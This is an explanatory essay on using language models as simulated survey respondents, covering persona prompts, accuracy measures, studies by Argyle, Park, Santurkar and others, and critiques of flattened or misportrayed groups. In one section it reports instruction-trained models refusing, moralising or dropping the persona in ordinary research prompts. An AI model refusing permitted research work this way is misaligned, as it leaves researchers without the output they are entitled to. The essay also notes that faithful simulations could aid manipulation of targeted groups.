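# Simulating Demographic Groups with Language Models: Research Validity and the Risk of Manipulation

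## How a language model is asked to answer as a member of a group

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. The models behind ChatGPT and similar products can answer survey questions as a person the user describes. Researchers call a set of answers given this way a simulated respondent, and a group of simulated respondents that stands in for a human population a silicon sample.

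*Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) describes how the polling firm Verasight built a silicon sample in 2025. The firm wrote a short description of each of the 1,500 American adults who had answered its own June poll. One typical description was of a 61-year-old white woman in Florida with a bachelor's degree and an income between $50,000 and $75,000, a moderate who mostly votes as an independent. The firm then asked the model whether she approves of the way Donald Trump is handling the presidency. The model had to choose "don't know" or one of four answers ranging from strong approval to strong disapproval. Verasight did this for all 1,500 people and compared the model's answers with the human ones. Trump's approval was 39% in the silicon sample and 42% in the real poll.

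Whether a gap like that matters depends on what the answers are for, and users of the method have different purposes. In *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025) count hundreds of academic projects that have relied on it, most of them since a 2023 study found that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, could reproduce the voting patterns of many American groups. Survey designers would like to use it for trial runs. Gligorić, in *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, puts the cost of a four-week survey at $20,000 and proposes testing different wordings of a question on simulated respondents before showing any to people. Businesses have also taken up the method. Recht (2026), who is skeptical of it, refers in *Frontiers in Making up People* to "multiple hot startups and hundreds of research papers". Political campaigns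 now use it too. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) describes focus groups of hundreds or thousands of AI-generated voters, whom a campaign can question without meeting anyone. In *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters*, published in the trade magazine *Campaigns & Elections*, Greenwood (2026) grants that such voters may yield some useful predictions but calls them fundamentally different from human beings.

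The Pew Research Center, a leading American pollster, does not create or model synthetic opinion, according to *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* (Deane, 2026). Pew did test the method, and *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that it estimated public opinion poorly, with especially frequent errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

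The debate is about whether simulated answers are valid research data, and for which purposes. It is also about whether making them more faithful makes them more useful for manipulation, meaning influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Simulated answers that are too inaccurate for a pollster, who needs percentages that are right to within a few points, could still help a manipulator, who may only need to learn which of two messages works better.

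### From a list of traits to a percentage

A researcher first chooses which traits to give each simulated respondent. Verasight took age, gender, race, education, income, state, ideology and party from the people in its own poll, so every simulated respondent had a human counterpart. A researcher without such data can draw traits from the overall make-up of a group. In *Random Silicon Sampling*, Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024) did this with the 2020 American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters. They calculated how its 5,441 respondents divided on each of eight traits, then drew a value for each trait at random to create 5,441 invented people. Because they drew each trait separately, the method ignores how traits go together and will produce a larger share of liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats than there is in the American population.

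The next step is to write the persona prompt, the text that specifies whom the model should answer as. Early users found the wording by trial and error. According to the *Supporting Information for Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, the first attempts in an April 2023 experiment often produced refusals or rambling text. The model refused less often when the researchers told it to use only the political knowledge the person would have. They then specified the layout of the answer, including the columns of a table.

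Many persona prompts give little detail about the person. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, a study from the company Minds AI Labs, Doudkin (2026) built panels of 500 simulated respondents, describing each with four traits. Each panel had only 57 to 120 distinct prompts.

The researcher can simply record the option that the model writes. With some models, the researcher can also read the probability of every candidate for the next word, which gives a figure for each option from a single run. Alternatively, the prompt can ask the model to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely the person is to choose each option.

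Whether simulated respondents tick boxes or give probabilities matters a great deal. Doudkin gave five models checklists on which a respondent may tick more than one box, and counted each option once per model. When the simulated respondents ticked boxes, nobody in the panel chose 66 of the 128 options. When the same personas gave probabilities, no option came out at zero, though Doudkin points out that an average of probabilities is almost never exactly zero. The box-ticking result is still striking. Among the real Americans, 22.1% had visited an emergency room, but two of the five models produced panels in which nobody had.

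The instructions may be part of the cause. Verasight instructed the model to give the most likely answer for the persona. If 55% of people who fit a persona hold one view, a model that follows this instruction perfectly will give that view every time, and the views of the other 45% will not appear. But the wording cannot be the only cause. Doudkin instructed the model to give what was "typical and plausible", and removing that phrase did not change the number of empty options on one checklist.

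Finally the researcher repeats the question across all the personas, weights the answers so that each group counts in proportion to its size, and compares the result with human answers. In symbols, the simulated share for an answer *a* is

$$\hat{P}(a)=\sum_g w_g\,P(a\mid g)$$

where $w_g$ is the share of group *g* in the population and $P(a\mid g)$ is the probability that the model gives answer *a* for a persona from that group. The weights come from a census or a good survey, so they correct for the fact that some kinds of people write far more of the internet than others. They do nothing about errors in $P(a\mid g)$. If the model's answers for Hispanic voters are wrong, counting Hispanic voters correctly will not help.

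### Why it can work, and what instruction training changes

A persona prompt may work because context changes what a model predicts. In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across trillions of words, mostly written by people. Churchgoers, union members and retired teachers all wrote some of that text, and it contains opinions about guns or taxes alongside clues about who holds them. To predict it well, a model has to adjust to those clues, and a persona prompt supplies them deliberately. How closely the answers match the real group's has to be tested. Researchers use the term "algorithmic fidelity" for the degree to which a model, given a group's traits, reproduces that group's pattern of attitudes.

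Most users never use a model in this raw state. Developers then train it to follow instructions, give answers that human raters prefer, and refuse harmful requests. Lyman and colleagues compared six open models from Google, Meta and Mistral before and after this further training. They gave each model 450 variants of an unfinished first-person statement. In some, for example, the speaker is a gay person who likes, dislikes or feels neutral about straight people and is about to give an opinion of them.

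The raw models refused in about 2% of completions and moralised in about 1%. Given the same prompt, the instruction-trained models moralised in about 40% of completions and dropped the persona to write as an AI assistant in two thirds. Adding a line that told the models not to editorialise or respond as an assistant reduced the share written as an assistant to about a quarter. Even with that line, only about 9% of completions contained anything negative about the other group, compared with roughly a third for the raw models. A third of the prompts had explicitly called for dislike, so a survey of prejudice run on these models would find very little of it.

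Raw models have problems too. Given a set of instructions, they tend to continue with more instructions, and they can struggle with multiple-choice questions, which make up most of a typical survey. Lyman and colleagues therefore do not recommend one kind of model over the other. They do cite earlier findings that the second stage makes a model's output less varied and its probabilities less faithful to the text it learned from, which is a problem for researchers who want to capture the spread of opinion within a group. The exact rates are specific to those six models and a deliberately bare prompt, but their direction follows from what developers train for. Some researchers try to reverse the second stage's effects by fine-tuning, which means training the model further, usually on real survey answers.

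### A population, a subgroup or one person

A simulation can be accurate about a whole population's percentages, about those of a subgroup such as Black adults or people under 30, or about one particular person's answer. Morris checked all three on the Trump question. For the whole population (the topline), the best model missed by an average of 4 percentage points per answer option and the worst by 23. The best was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the newer o3 and GPT-5 did worse. Across racial and age groups, the best model's average error was 8 points. It had 85% of Black respondents disapproving of Trump, compared with 70% in the poll. At the individual level, it simulated about one in five of the people who disapproved of Trump as supporters. Verasight's later summary, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, reports errors of up to 30 points for small subgroups.

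Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in this result. Some of the subgroup gap is also noise in the human poll, because a sample of 1,500 adults contains perhaps 200 Black respondents, and a percentage based on 200 people has a margin of error of about six points. Still, arithmetic explains the general pattern. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the total, so the overall result can look accurate even when many of the individual answers are wrong.

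In the real survey used in Sun and colleagues' experiment, 58.9% of respondents chose Joe Biden over Trump. A silicon sample that copied the respondents' traits gave Biden 55.6%, while ten samples of invented people with randomly shuffled traits gave him between 56.6% and 58.0%. The invented samples came closer to the survey, so an accurate overall result is little evidence that the model has simulated particular people.

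Doudkin also asked the models, without a persona in the prompt, to estimate what percentage of the population would tick each box. These estimates were off by 6.27 points on average, compared with 12.39 for the simulated panels that ticked boxes. Panels that gave probabilities did slightly better than the direct estimates, with an average error of 5.34 points after an adjustment for a limit on the number of ticks. A researcher who wants only the overall percentages may not need simulated respondents.

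Demographic traits alone limit how well any model can predict one person's answers. Gligorić gives an example from a diet survey. Among women aged 66 to 70 who weigh 60 to 70 kilograms, are non-Hispanic white and follow no special diet, actual energy intake on a given day ranges from roughly 500 to 2,500 kilocalories. The same persona prompt describes all of these women, so a model can't use it to tell which of them ate less that day.

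### Measuring the gap

Topline error is the difference, in percentage points, between the simulated and real shares for an answer. Researchers usually average it over the answer options, ignoring the sign, and call the result the mean absolute error. On a question with many rare answers, a simulation can miss all of them and still have a low average error, because each one adds little to it.

Total variation distance compares the full distributions of answers from the real and simulated groups. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two groups' shares for each answer, which equals the smallest fraction of simulated respondents who would have to change their answers for the distributions to match. If 55% of a real group agree with a statement, 30% are neutral and 15% disagree, while the simulated group splits 90%, 8% and 2%, the distance is 0.35.

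| Answer | Real | Simulated | Difference | Real, running total | Simulated, running total | Difference in running totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 55 | 90 | 35 | 55 | 90 | 35 |
| Neutral | 30 | 8 | 22 | 85 | 98 | 13 |
| Disagree | 15 | 2 | 13 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 70 | | | 48 |

Half of 70 points is 35, so the total variation distance is 0.35. In a real case, Verasight asked people about loosening local zoning rules, and 28% were in favour, 43% were against and 29% did not know. The model's figures were 59%, 41% and 0%, a distance of 0.31.

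When the answers have an order, the Wasserstein distance also takes into account how far off the misplaced people are. It adds up the differences between the running totals, which gives 0.48 answer steps per respondent in the table. To match the human answers, 22 of every 100 simulated members must move one step, from "agree" to "neutral", and 13 must move two steps, to "disagree", for a total of 48 steps. Some authors divide by the length of the scale, here two steps, and would report 0.24. Sun and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match and has no upper limit. Measured from the human answers to the simulated ones, it is infinite if no simulated member gives an answer that some real people chose, as happened with "don't know" on zoning.

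Individual accuracy is the share of people whose own answer the model reproduces. Distorting the group's distribution of answers can raise this score while worsening the other measures. If everyone in the table's real group has the same persona prompt, a model that always answers "agree" matches 55% of individuals, the highest accuracy possible, but it portrays the group as unanimous. A model that answers at random in the true proportions of 55, 30 and 15 portrays the group perfectly but matches an individual's answer only 41.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.30² + 0.15²). The distorted 90-8-2 model scores higher, at about 52%.

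None of these measures shows how answers to different questions are related. Two samples can both split evenly on gun control and on abortion, even if in one the same people take the liberal side on both and in the other the two opinions are unrelated. Researchers therefore compute the correlation between questions, often with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a complete one, and compare the human and simulated values. Correlation is also used more loosely to score how well simulated subgroup percentages track real ones, but this can make a model look more accurate than it is. Verasight's best model scored 0.93 despite an average subgroup error of 8 points, because errors that shift every group by the same amount or stretch the distances between groups don't lower a correlation.

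## The case for using simulated respondents in research

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) argued in *Out of One, Many* that a language model contains many biases, each resembling the outlook of some group of people. A persona prompt selects one of these outlooks. If it matches the group's actual outlook closely enough, a researcher can treat the biases as data. Before researchers used language models as survey respondents, most discussion of bias in these models treated it as a single fault of the whole model, to be reduced.

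### One model, many populations

Argyle and colleagues coined the term "algorithmic fidelity" for the closeness of that match and proposed four criteria for it. People should be unable to tell the model's answers from human ones (the social science Turing test). Readers should be able to infer the persona's traits from the answers (backward continuity). The answers should follow naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content (forward continuity). Attitudes, traits and behaviour should be related in the simulated sample as they are among real people (pattern correspondence). Argyle and colleagues set no numerical thresholds and asked instead for repeated support across datasets, measures and groups, so two researchers can disagree about whether the same results show that a model has passed.

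They tested GPT-3 on these criteria in three studies. For each real survey respondent, they wrote a "backstory", a few first-person sentences based on that person's answers, such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican." Using real people's traits also corrects for GPT-3's skewed estimates of US demographics. When GPT-3 predicted a trait from a person's other answers, its predictions made the sample 97% white and 76% male, compared with 80% and 48% in the survey.

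The first study drew on a survey in which Americans had listed four words to describe Democrats and four to describe Republicans. GPT-3 produced the same kind of lists for 2,107 simulated respondents. One of them, a rich young Republican, described Democrats as liberal, socialist, communist and atheist. The researchers hired 2,873 people to judge the lists without knowing where each came from. The judges thought that humans had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. They guessed the writer's party correctly for about 60% of the human lists and a little over 52% of the simulated ones, compared with 33% by chance. GPT-3's lists therefore contained clues to party, though weaker ones than the human lists did.

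The second study simulated votes using backstories drawn from the American National Election Studies of 2012, 2016 and 2020. Each backstory included up to ten facts, such as race, age, church attendance, ideology and party. GPT-3 completed a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for", and the researchers counted any probability above 50% for the Republican as a Republican vote. The correlation between simulated and real votes was 0.90 in 2012, 0.92 in 2016 and 0.94 in 2020. GPT-3 cannot have memorised the 2020 result because its training text ended in 2019.

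These are tetrachoric correlations, which assume that each yes-or-no vote reflects an underlying leaning that varies continuously. They are a poor guide to how accurate the percentages were. GPT-3's Republican share was about 1 point too low in 2012, 4.5 points too low in 2016 and 6 points too high in 2020, the year with the best correlation. The results also varied a lot between groups. In the table, kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

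| Group, 2020 election | Correlation | Same vote | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 0.94 | 89% | 0.77 |
| Strong partisans | 1.00 | 97% | 0.95 |
| Weak partisans | 0.84 | 82% | 0.63 |
| Independents | 0.02 | 53% | 0.02 |
| Black respondents | 0.81 | 94% | 0.49 |
| Very interested in politics | 0.97 | 92% | 0.84 |
| Not at all interested in politics | 0.83 | 81% | 0.62 |

Much of GPT-3's accuracy in predicting votes comes from party affiliation, because the backstory states it and strong partisans nearly always vote for their own side. For independents who lean towards neither party, GPT-3 was right 59% of the time in 2012, 62% in 2016 and 53% in 2020, not much better than tossing a coin. Argyle and colleagues call this the one exception in their results and point out that political scientists also expect such voters to be hard to predict. That is fair, but these independents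 are also a good test of what the model can infer without a party label. There is some evidence that it can infer something from other facts. When the researchers removed both party and ideology from the backstories, the remaining eight facts together still predicted votes better than any single fact did.

GPT-3 matched 94% of Black respondents' votes, but Black voters in the survey overwhelmingly chose the Democrat, so a model that always predicted a Democratic vote would score about as well. This is why kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.49.

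In the third study, GPT-3 predicted each of a person's twelve survey answers from 2016 using the other eleven. The researchers then measured how strongly each pair of answers went together, using Cramér's V. On average, the simulated associations were only 0.026 weaker than the real ones, but some errors were large. The link between being interested in politics and discussing it was 0.40 among real people and 0.16 when GPT-3 filled in whether they discussed it. GPT-3 was much less accurate on percentages than on associations, so a silicon sample can reproduce many of the relationships in a population and still be useless as a poll. Among the simulated voters, 52% chose someone other than Donald Trump or Hillary Clinton, compared with 8% in the survey.

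Argyle and colleagues concluded that researchers could use GPT-3 to explore hypotheses about American politics before paying for human data. They also warned that models that simulate groups this accurately could help people target those groups with misinformation, manipulation or fraud.

### Simulating a thousand particular people

*Out of One, Many* did not claim to predict individuals. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to do so by giving the model much more information about each person than a list of traits. They recruited 1,052 Americans, and an AI interviewer spoke with each for about two hours. It followed a script by sociologists that covers people's life stories and views on current issues, and added its own follow-up questions. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. To simulate a participant, the researchers put the whole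 transcript into the prompt and instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o to imitate that person.

The participants also answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, and answered them again two weeks later. People do not always repeat themselves, and on average only 81.25% of their second answers matched their first. The simulations matched 68.85% of the first answers. Normalised accuracy divides the simulation's score by the person's own consistency:

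$$\frac{68.85}{81.25}\approx 0.85$$

A score of 1 would mean that the simulation predicts people's answers as well as people reproduce their own. Nearly a third of the simulation's answers were wrong despite its score of 0.85, because the score divides accuracy by people's consistency. This adjustment is reasonable, because no method should be expected to predict an answer that the person would change within two weeks.

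Normalised accuracy was 0.71 when the prompt gave only age, gender, race and political ideology, and 0.70 when it gave a paragraph that participants had written about themselves. Interviews also improved predictions of personality, raising the normalised correlation from 0.55 with demographic prompts to 0.80. They gave no significant advantage in predicting behaviour in five economic games, in which participants played for real money and decided how much to share with or trust another player.

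In 2026 Park and colleagues revised the study as *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, rerunning the simulations with a much newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Because the interviews might simply contain the answers to the survey, they checked all 54,694 pairings of interview and survey questions and removed 27 survey questions that were too similar to something in the interview. Simulations based on demographics now matched 60.4% of people's answers, and those based on interviews matched 69.4%. Adding people's answers to other survey questions to the interviews raised this to 72.8%, compared with 79.5% when people retook the survey themselves. The economic games again showed no gain, and the simulated players remained more coldly rational than the real ones.

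In 2024, interviews narrowed the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted racial groups from 3.3 percentage points to 2.1, but in the 2026 analysis they widened it. Both gaps may be small, but fairness between groups was one of the main arguments for using interviews, and that fairness seems to depend on the model.

Three of the researchers cofounded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth holds shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but made the revisions afterwards.

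### Whether the known faults can be fixed

Proponents do not deny that simulated respondents have faults. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, list five and argue that all of them are tractable:

- Simulated answers vary too little. In one game, players pick a number from 11 to 20, receive that many points, and get 20 more if their number is exactly one below their opponent's. Models almost always pick 19 or 20, while the median human choice is 17.
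- Models misrepresent particular groups. Training against stereotypes can make this worse: a model that assumes half of chief executives are women will be wrong about large American companies, where about 90% are men.
- Developers train models to please users, which can make simulated people too agreeable and too trusting.
- A model may reach a humanlike result by a very unhuman route. In personality tests, for instance, the broad patterns look right but the answers to individual questions do not.
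- Accuracy may fall on populations, questions or situations that researchers have not studied much.

They suggest that researchers can already try to fix the first three faults by using interviews in place of bare demographic labels, fine-tuning the model on social science data, or asking it to predict a group's answers as an expert would, without playing a member of the group. They think the disappointing results so far are weak evidence of what is possible, because most studies have used only a few of these methods. They concede that the last two faults are more fundamental and may require a better theory of how language models work. They also cite encouraging results, including GPT-4's success in predicting the average effects of treatments in 70 experiments, but acknowledge that accuracy drops substantially for predictions about groups.

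This optimism rests partly on the expectation that models will keep improving. *Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025) reports that Anthis thought in July 2025 that one more year of work could bring substantial improvements if other researchers joined in. The two versions of the interview study give a rough idea of how much better models alone can help. Moving from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5 raised the accuracy of interview-based simulations from 68.9% to 69.4%, or from 85% to 87% of the participants' own consistency. The comparison is imperfect because the later analysis left out 27 questions, but the gain is tiny for models released about two years apart, in a period when AI advanced very quickly. Adding survey answers to the interviews helped more. A likely explanation is that a two-hour interview reveals only so much about a person's other opinions, and a more capable model cannot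 recover what the person never mentioned.

### What researchers would use them for

The simplest argument for simulated respondents is that they save money. *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (2025) gives high costs, long timelines and falling response rates as the reasons to look for an alternative to questionnaires. GPT-3's part in the word-list study cost $29, while Gligorić estimates that a four-week survey costs $20,000. Such savings matter most to students and to researchers in poor countries, who may have no budget for human participants. Simulating particular people can still be expensive at first. Park and colleagues paid $90 to each participant who completed both rounds, about $95,000 in total before bonuses, though they can reuse the interviews for new questions.

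Anthis and colleagues rank the possible uses by difficulty. They think simulations are already good enough for pilot studies and for exploring ideas, where a false lead does little harm because human data will follow. More demanding uses include repeating a published study and checking whether its result holds when the method changes. The most demanding are complete studies without human participants, including studies that nobody could run on people. Researchers also hope to simulate people whom surveys miss. Only some of these uses require the simulation to be right about subgroups.

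| Use | What has to be right | Are accurate subgroups necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a wording or an experimental condition | Which version works better overall | Not unless groups react differently |
| Pilot run to decide how many people to recruit | Size of the effect and spread of answers | Only if the study compares groups |
| Exploring ideas for a later study | Which relationships are worth testing | Only for ideas about groups |
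| Repeating a study or varying its method | Direction and size of the original effect | Only if the original result concerns groups |
| Complete study without human participants | Everything the study reports | Usually |
| Replacing people whom surveys miss | That group's own answers | Always |
| Dangerous or unethical experiment | The effect on people nobody can test | Yes, if some people are at greater risk |

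The case is strongest for the uses at the top of the table. Luke Hewitt, who led the work on predicting experiments, told Miller that trust in the model matters less when it only helps to select experimental conditions or the wording of a question. He said he would simulate a study of messages about climate change or vaccines before running it. A poor suggestion from the model would waste one condition in an experiment that still has human participants. But one purpose of piloting a questionnaire is to find out who misunderstands it, and a model that reads fluently may understand questions that would confuse someone with little schooling.

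Using simulations to decide how many people to recruit is risky because they can exaggerate the size of an effect. Park and colleagues ran five published experiments on both their participants and the 2024 simulations. The same four experiments showed an effect in both groups, but some of the effects were much larger in the simulations. In an experiment on fairness and emotion, the difference between conditions was 0.40 standard deviations among the real participants and 1.48 among the simulated ones. A researcher needs about 100 people in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.40. Someone who relied on the simulated figure would recruit fewer than ten per condition and would probably miss the effect. The exaggeration may be partly due to simulated answers varying too little, because an effect measured in standard deviations grows as the spread of answers shrinks.

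Simulation is most promising for experiments that would harm people, but these simulations are also the hardest to check. In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram led participants to believe that they were giving a stranger painful electric shocks, which an ethics board would be unlikely to allow today. Other experiments are too big to run, such as changing a national policy to see what happens. Anthis and colleagues suggest validating such simulations in parts, by testing on people the components that are safe and small enough. This helps if the parts behave the same way together as they do separately, which is hard to establish for extreme situations. Anthis and colleagues also ask whether sufficiently humanlike simulations might one day deserve ethical protection themselves. If so, simulating a harmful experiment would not settle the ethical problem.

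### People whom surveys miss

People who rarely answer surveys may differ from those who answer them, and Anthis and colleagues hope that simulation could help with this problem. But a model learns about a group mainly from text, and many of the groups that surveys miss probably also appear less often in text. Anthis and colleagues report that models overrepresent the opinions of wealthy, young and liberal people in Western countries, and they consider simulations likely to be less accurate for groups that science has studied less.

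The evidence mostly supports that worry. In the voting study, GPT-3 was less accurate for people with no interest in politics, who are also less likely to take part in a political survey. According to *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026), a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues found that adults of 65 or over were among the groups whose opinions models reflected least well by default. Describing a group in the prompt helped only modestly with the groups they tried, which did not include age groups. *Population Fidelity* (2026) cites research in which models favoured dominant viewpoints and flattened smaller countries and subgroups, and a study in which the groups that models favoured changed arbitrarily between models and topics. Researchers cannot correct for such arbitrary errors as they could for an error that always went in the same direction.

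Interviews could supply what the training text lacks, but only if researchers can find the people to interview. Park and colleagues aimed for a sample in which 10.6% had not finished high school but ended up with 2.3%, or about 24 people, which is too few to show whether the method works for that group.

A more modest idea is to ask a model which people a survey is likely to miss, so that researchers can make an extra effort to recruit them. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) tested this on a survey of Floridians after Hurricane Milton. The model correctly listed Hispanic residents among the most under-represented groups. But it put Black residents at the top of the list, although their share of the sample was within one percentage point of their share of the state's adults. The largest discrepancies were for people with a disability, who made up 29.1% of the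 sample but 14.0% of the population, and people with high incomes, who made up 10.5% of the sample but 15.0% of the population. The model could draw only on existing research on disaster surveys, which does not predict either pattern.

Simulation may work better for people who are hard to reach for other reasons. Surgeons and company directors often have no time for questionnaires, but they publish articles, give interviews and argue with one another in public, so a model has plenty of text to learn from. A researcher would still need answers from some real surgeons to check the simulated ones.

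## The case that simulated groups misrepresent real people

Critics make two objections to simulated respondents. The empirical objection is that the answers are wrong about the groups in question, in ways that accurate overall results hide. Better models could fix this problem. The objection of principle is that nobody gave these answers, so they cannot replace what members of a group have to say, however accurate they become.

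### What the early tests found

The best-known tests used models that developers have long since replaced. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys. They compared the answers with those of 60 American demographic groups, using a score based on the Wasserstein distance. All 60 groups were closer to the general public than any model was without a persona prompt. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change.

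The raw models came closest to moderates, Protestants, Catholics and people on low incomes, while OpenAI's instruction-trained models were closer to liberal, well-educated and well-off people. All nine models did poorly on people who were over 65, widowed or very religious. OpenAI had reported that almost none of the workers whose ratings shaped one of its models were over 65, which may partly explain the poor results.

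Santurkar and colleagues then asked the models to answer 500 contentious questions as members of 22 groups. They tried three styles of persona prompt and, for each question, kept the one that brought the model's answers closest to the real group's. This favours the models, because a researcher without the human answers could not know which prompt to keep. Even so, in most cases the match improved by a similar, modest amount for all groups, so the groups that a model had represented worst were still represented less well than the others.

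Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, tested GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, on "feeling thermometers", which ask people to rate a group, such as Muslims or the Republican Party, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The researchers created 30 simulated respondents for each of 7,530 real ones from the American National Election Studies. For all 11 groups they could compare, the simulated average was within one standard deviation of the human average. This is a loose test, since one standard deviation was roughly 20 points, but the simulated averages also put the groups in largely the right order from most to least liked.

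The errors were larger within each party than in the overall averages. Simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did, and such differences were often 10 to 20 points. The simulated respondents also agreed with one another too much. The gap between a person's rating of their own side and of the other side had a standard deviation of 31.4 points among real partisans, compared with 16.1 among simulated ones. That gap had also grown more since 2012 in GPT-3.5's responses than in real ones. A researcher who used the simulated figures to plan a survey on that growth would again recruit too few people, 16 instead of 129.

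Political scientists usually care less about averages than about how an opinion varies with one trait when the others stay the same. They might ask, for example, whether older people feel colder towards immigrants than younger people of the same party, race and education. A regression coefficient measures such a relationship. When Bisbee and colleagues ran the same regressions on simulated and human responses, 48% of the simulated coefficients differed significantly from the human ones, and 32% of those had the opposite sign. The 48% probably overstates how often a conclusion would change, because with thousands of respondents even small differences are statistically significant. The reversed signs are more serious, because a researcher using the simulated data would have got the direction of the relationship wrong for about 15% of all the coefficients.

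These results seem to contradict those of Argyle and colleagues, who found that GPT-3 kept the associations between survey answers nearly intact. But they used Cramér's V, which measures only the strength of an association, so one with the right strength and the wrong direction would have passed their test.

GPT-3.5 did best on ideology and much worse on age, race, gender and income. When Bisbee and colleagues limited the persona prompt to political traits, the errors were practically the same as with the full description, so the demographic details added almost nothing and the model was mainly simulating partisans. That fits the earlier voting study, in which GPT-3 did little better than chance on independents.

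### Why simulated groups come out too uniform

Always giving a group's commonest answer, as in the earlier example of individual accuracy, matches the most people but makes the group look unanimous. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, suggest that this explains variance collapse. Suppose that a share $p_i$ of a group holds opinion *i*, and that a model gives opinion *i* with probability $q_i$. The chance that the model's answer matches that of a randomly chosen member is

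$$\sum_i p_i q_i \le p_1$$

where $p_1$ is the share that holds the commonest opinion. The sum is a weighted average of the shares, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Training that rewards matches therefore pushes a model towards unanimity, even if the text it learned from contained every opinion in the right proportion.

Li and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and it depends on what the training rewards. Pre-training does not reward matches. It penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. On average this penalty is

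$$-\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

which is smallest when each $q_i$ equals $p_i$, meaning that the model's probabilities equal the real shares. A model that gave only the commonest answer would incur an infinite penalty as soon as someone disagreed. Pre-training should therefore preserve minority opinions, as far as the text contains them.

The later training on human ratings is a more likely cause, because it rewards whichever response raters prefer. Santurkar and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Text-davinci-003, a heavily tuned OpenAI model, typically gave one option a probability above 99%, and it also put approval of Joe Biden above 99%. Its answers resembled the most common opinions of liberals and moderates but lacked the disagreement that exists among real members of those groups.

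Giving each group's most common answer also exaggerates the differences between groups. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another agree with a statement. If every simulated member gives their group's most common answer, the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 100. This would explain how simulated groups can be both too uniform internally and too far apart, as the simulated partisans were. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found that newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, still greatly overstate how well identity predicts opinion.

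Instruction training can also suppress particular opinions. The models that Lyman and colleagues tested rarely expressed dislike of another group, even when the prompt called for it. Li and colleagues add that developers' rules about controversial subjects reflect a particular culture and politics, so a model may withhold opinions that are common in the group it is simulating. Bisbee and colleagues may have recorded a model update having this effect. They ran the same prompt in April, June and July 2023, and OpenAI updated the model in late June. The June ratings were close to the April ones, but by July the coldest ratings had become noticeably warmer. OpenAI did not disclose enough to establish the cause. It also planned to withdraw the older version in September, which would prevent anyone from repeating the original study.

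Small changes in the wording of a prompt can also change the simulated answers. When Bisbee and colleagues changed "You are a" to "I am a" in the persona prompt, the simulated parties became less hostile to each other, but the answers became less accurate overall. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of how the order of the answer options and the wording of the prompt affect simulated answers. Santurkar and colleagues' findings held up when they shuffled the options, so order does not account for them.

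Real people's answers also depend on how questions are asked. Kutzner and colleagues describe a 1991 study that asked people how satisfied they were with life in general and with one part of it. The correlation between the two answers was 0.32 when the general question came first and 0.67 when the specific question came first. A faithful simulation should reproduce shifts like this one, so stable answers are not always a good sign. The danger is shifts that real people would not show, especially if a researcher tries many prompts and reports only the one that gave the expected result.

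### Outsiders' portraits and caricatures

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, argue that a model's simulated answers often do not reflect the group's own point of view. Most text does not state who wrote it. A blind person who posts an opinion on immigration has little reason to mention being blind, so a model cannot learn that the opinion came from a blind person. The words "a blind person" appear mostly in text about blind people, much of it by sighted writers. A prompt that contains the label may therefore produce an outsider's idea of the group.

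To test this, Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 people and covered 16 identities:

- Black, White and Asian people
- women, men and non-binary people
- Black women, Black men, White women and White men
- baby boomers, millennials and Generation Z
- people with attention deficit disorder, with impaired vision and with no disability

Members of each group answered questions in their own words, and outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models then each answered every question 100 times for each identity. The researchers removed words that named the identity and used six measures to compare the models' answers with those of insiders and outsiders. Some counted shared words, some compared meaning, and others used ratings on a five-point scale.

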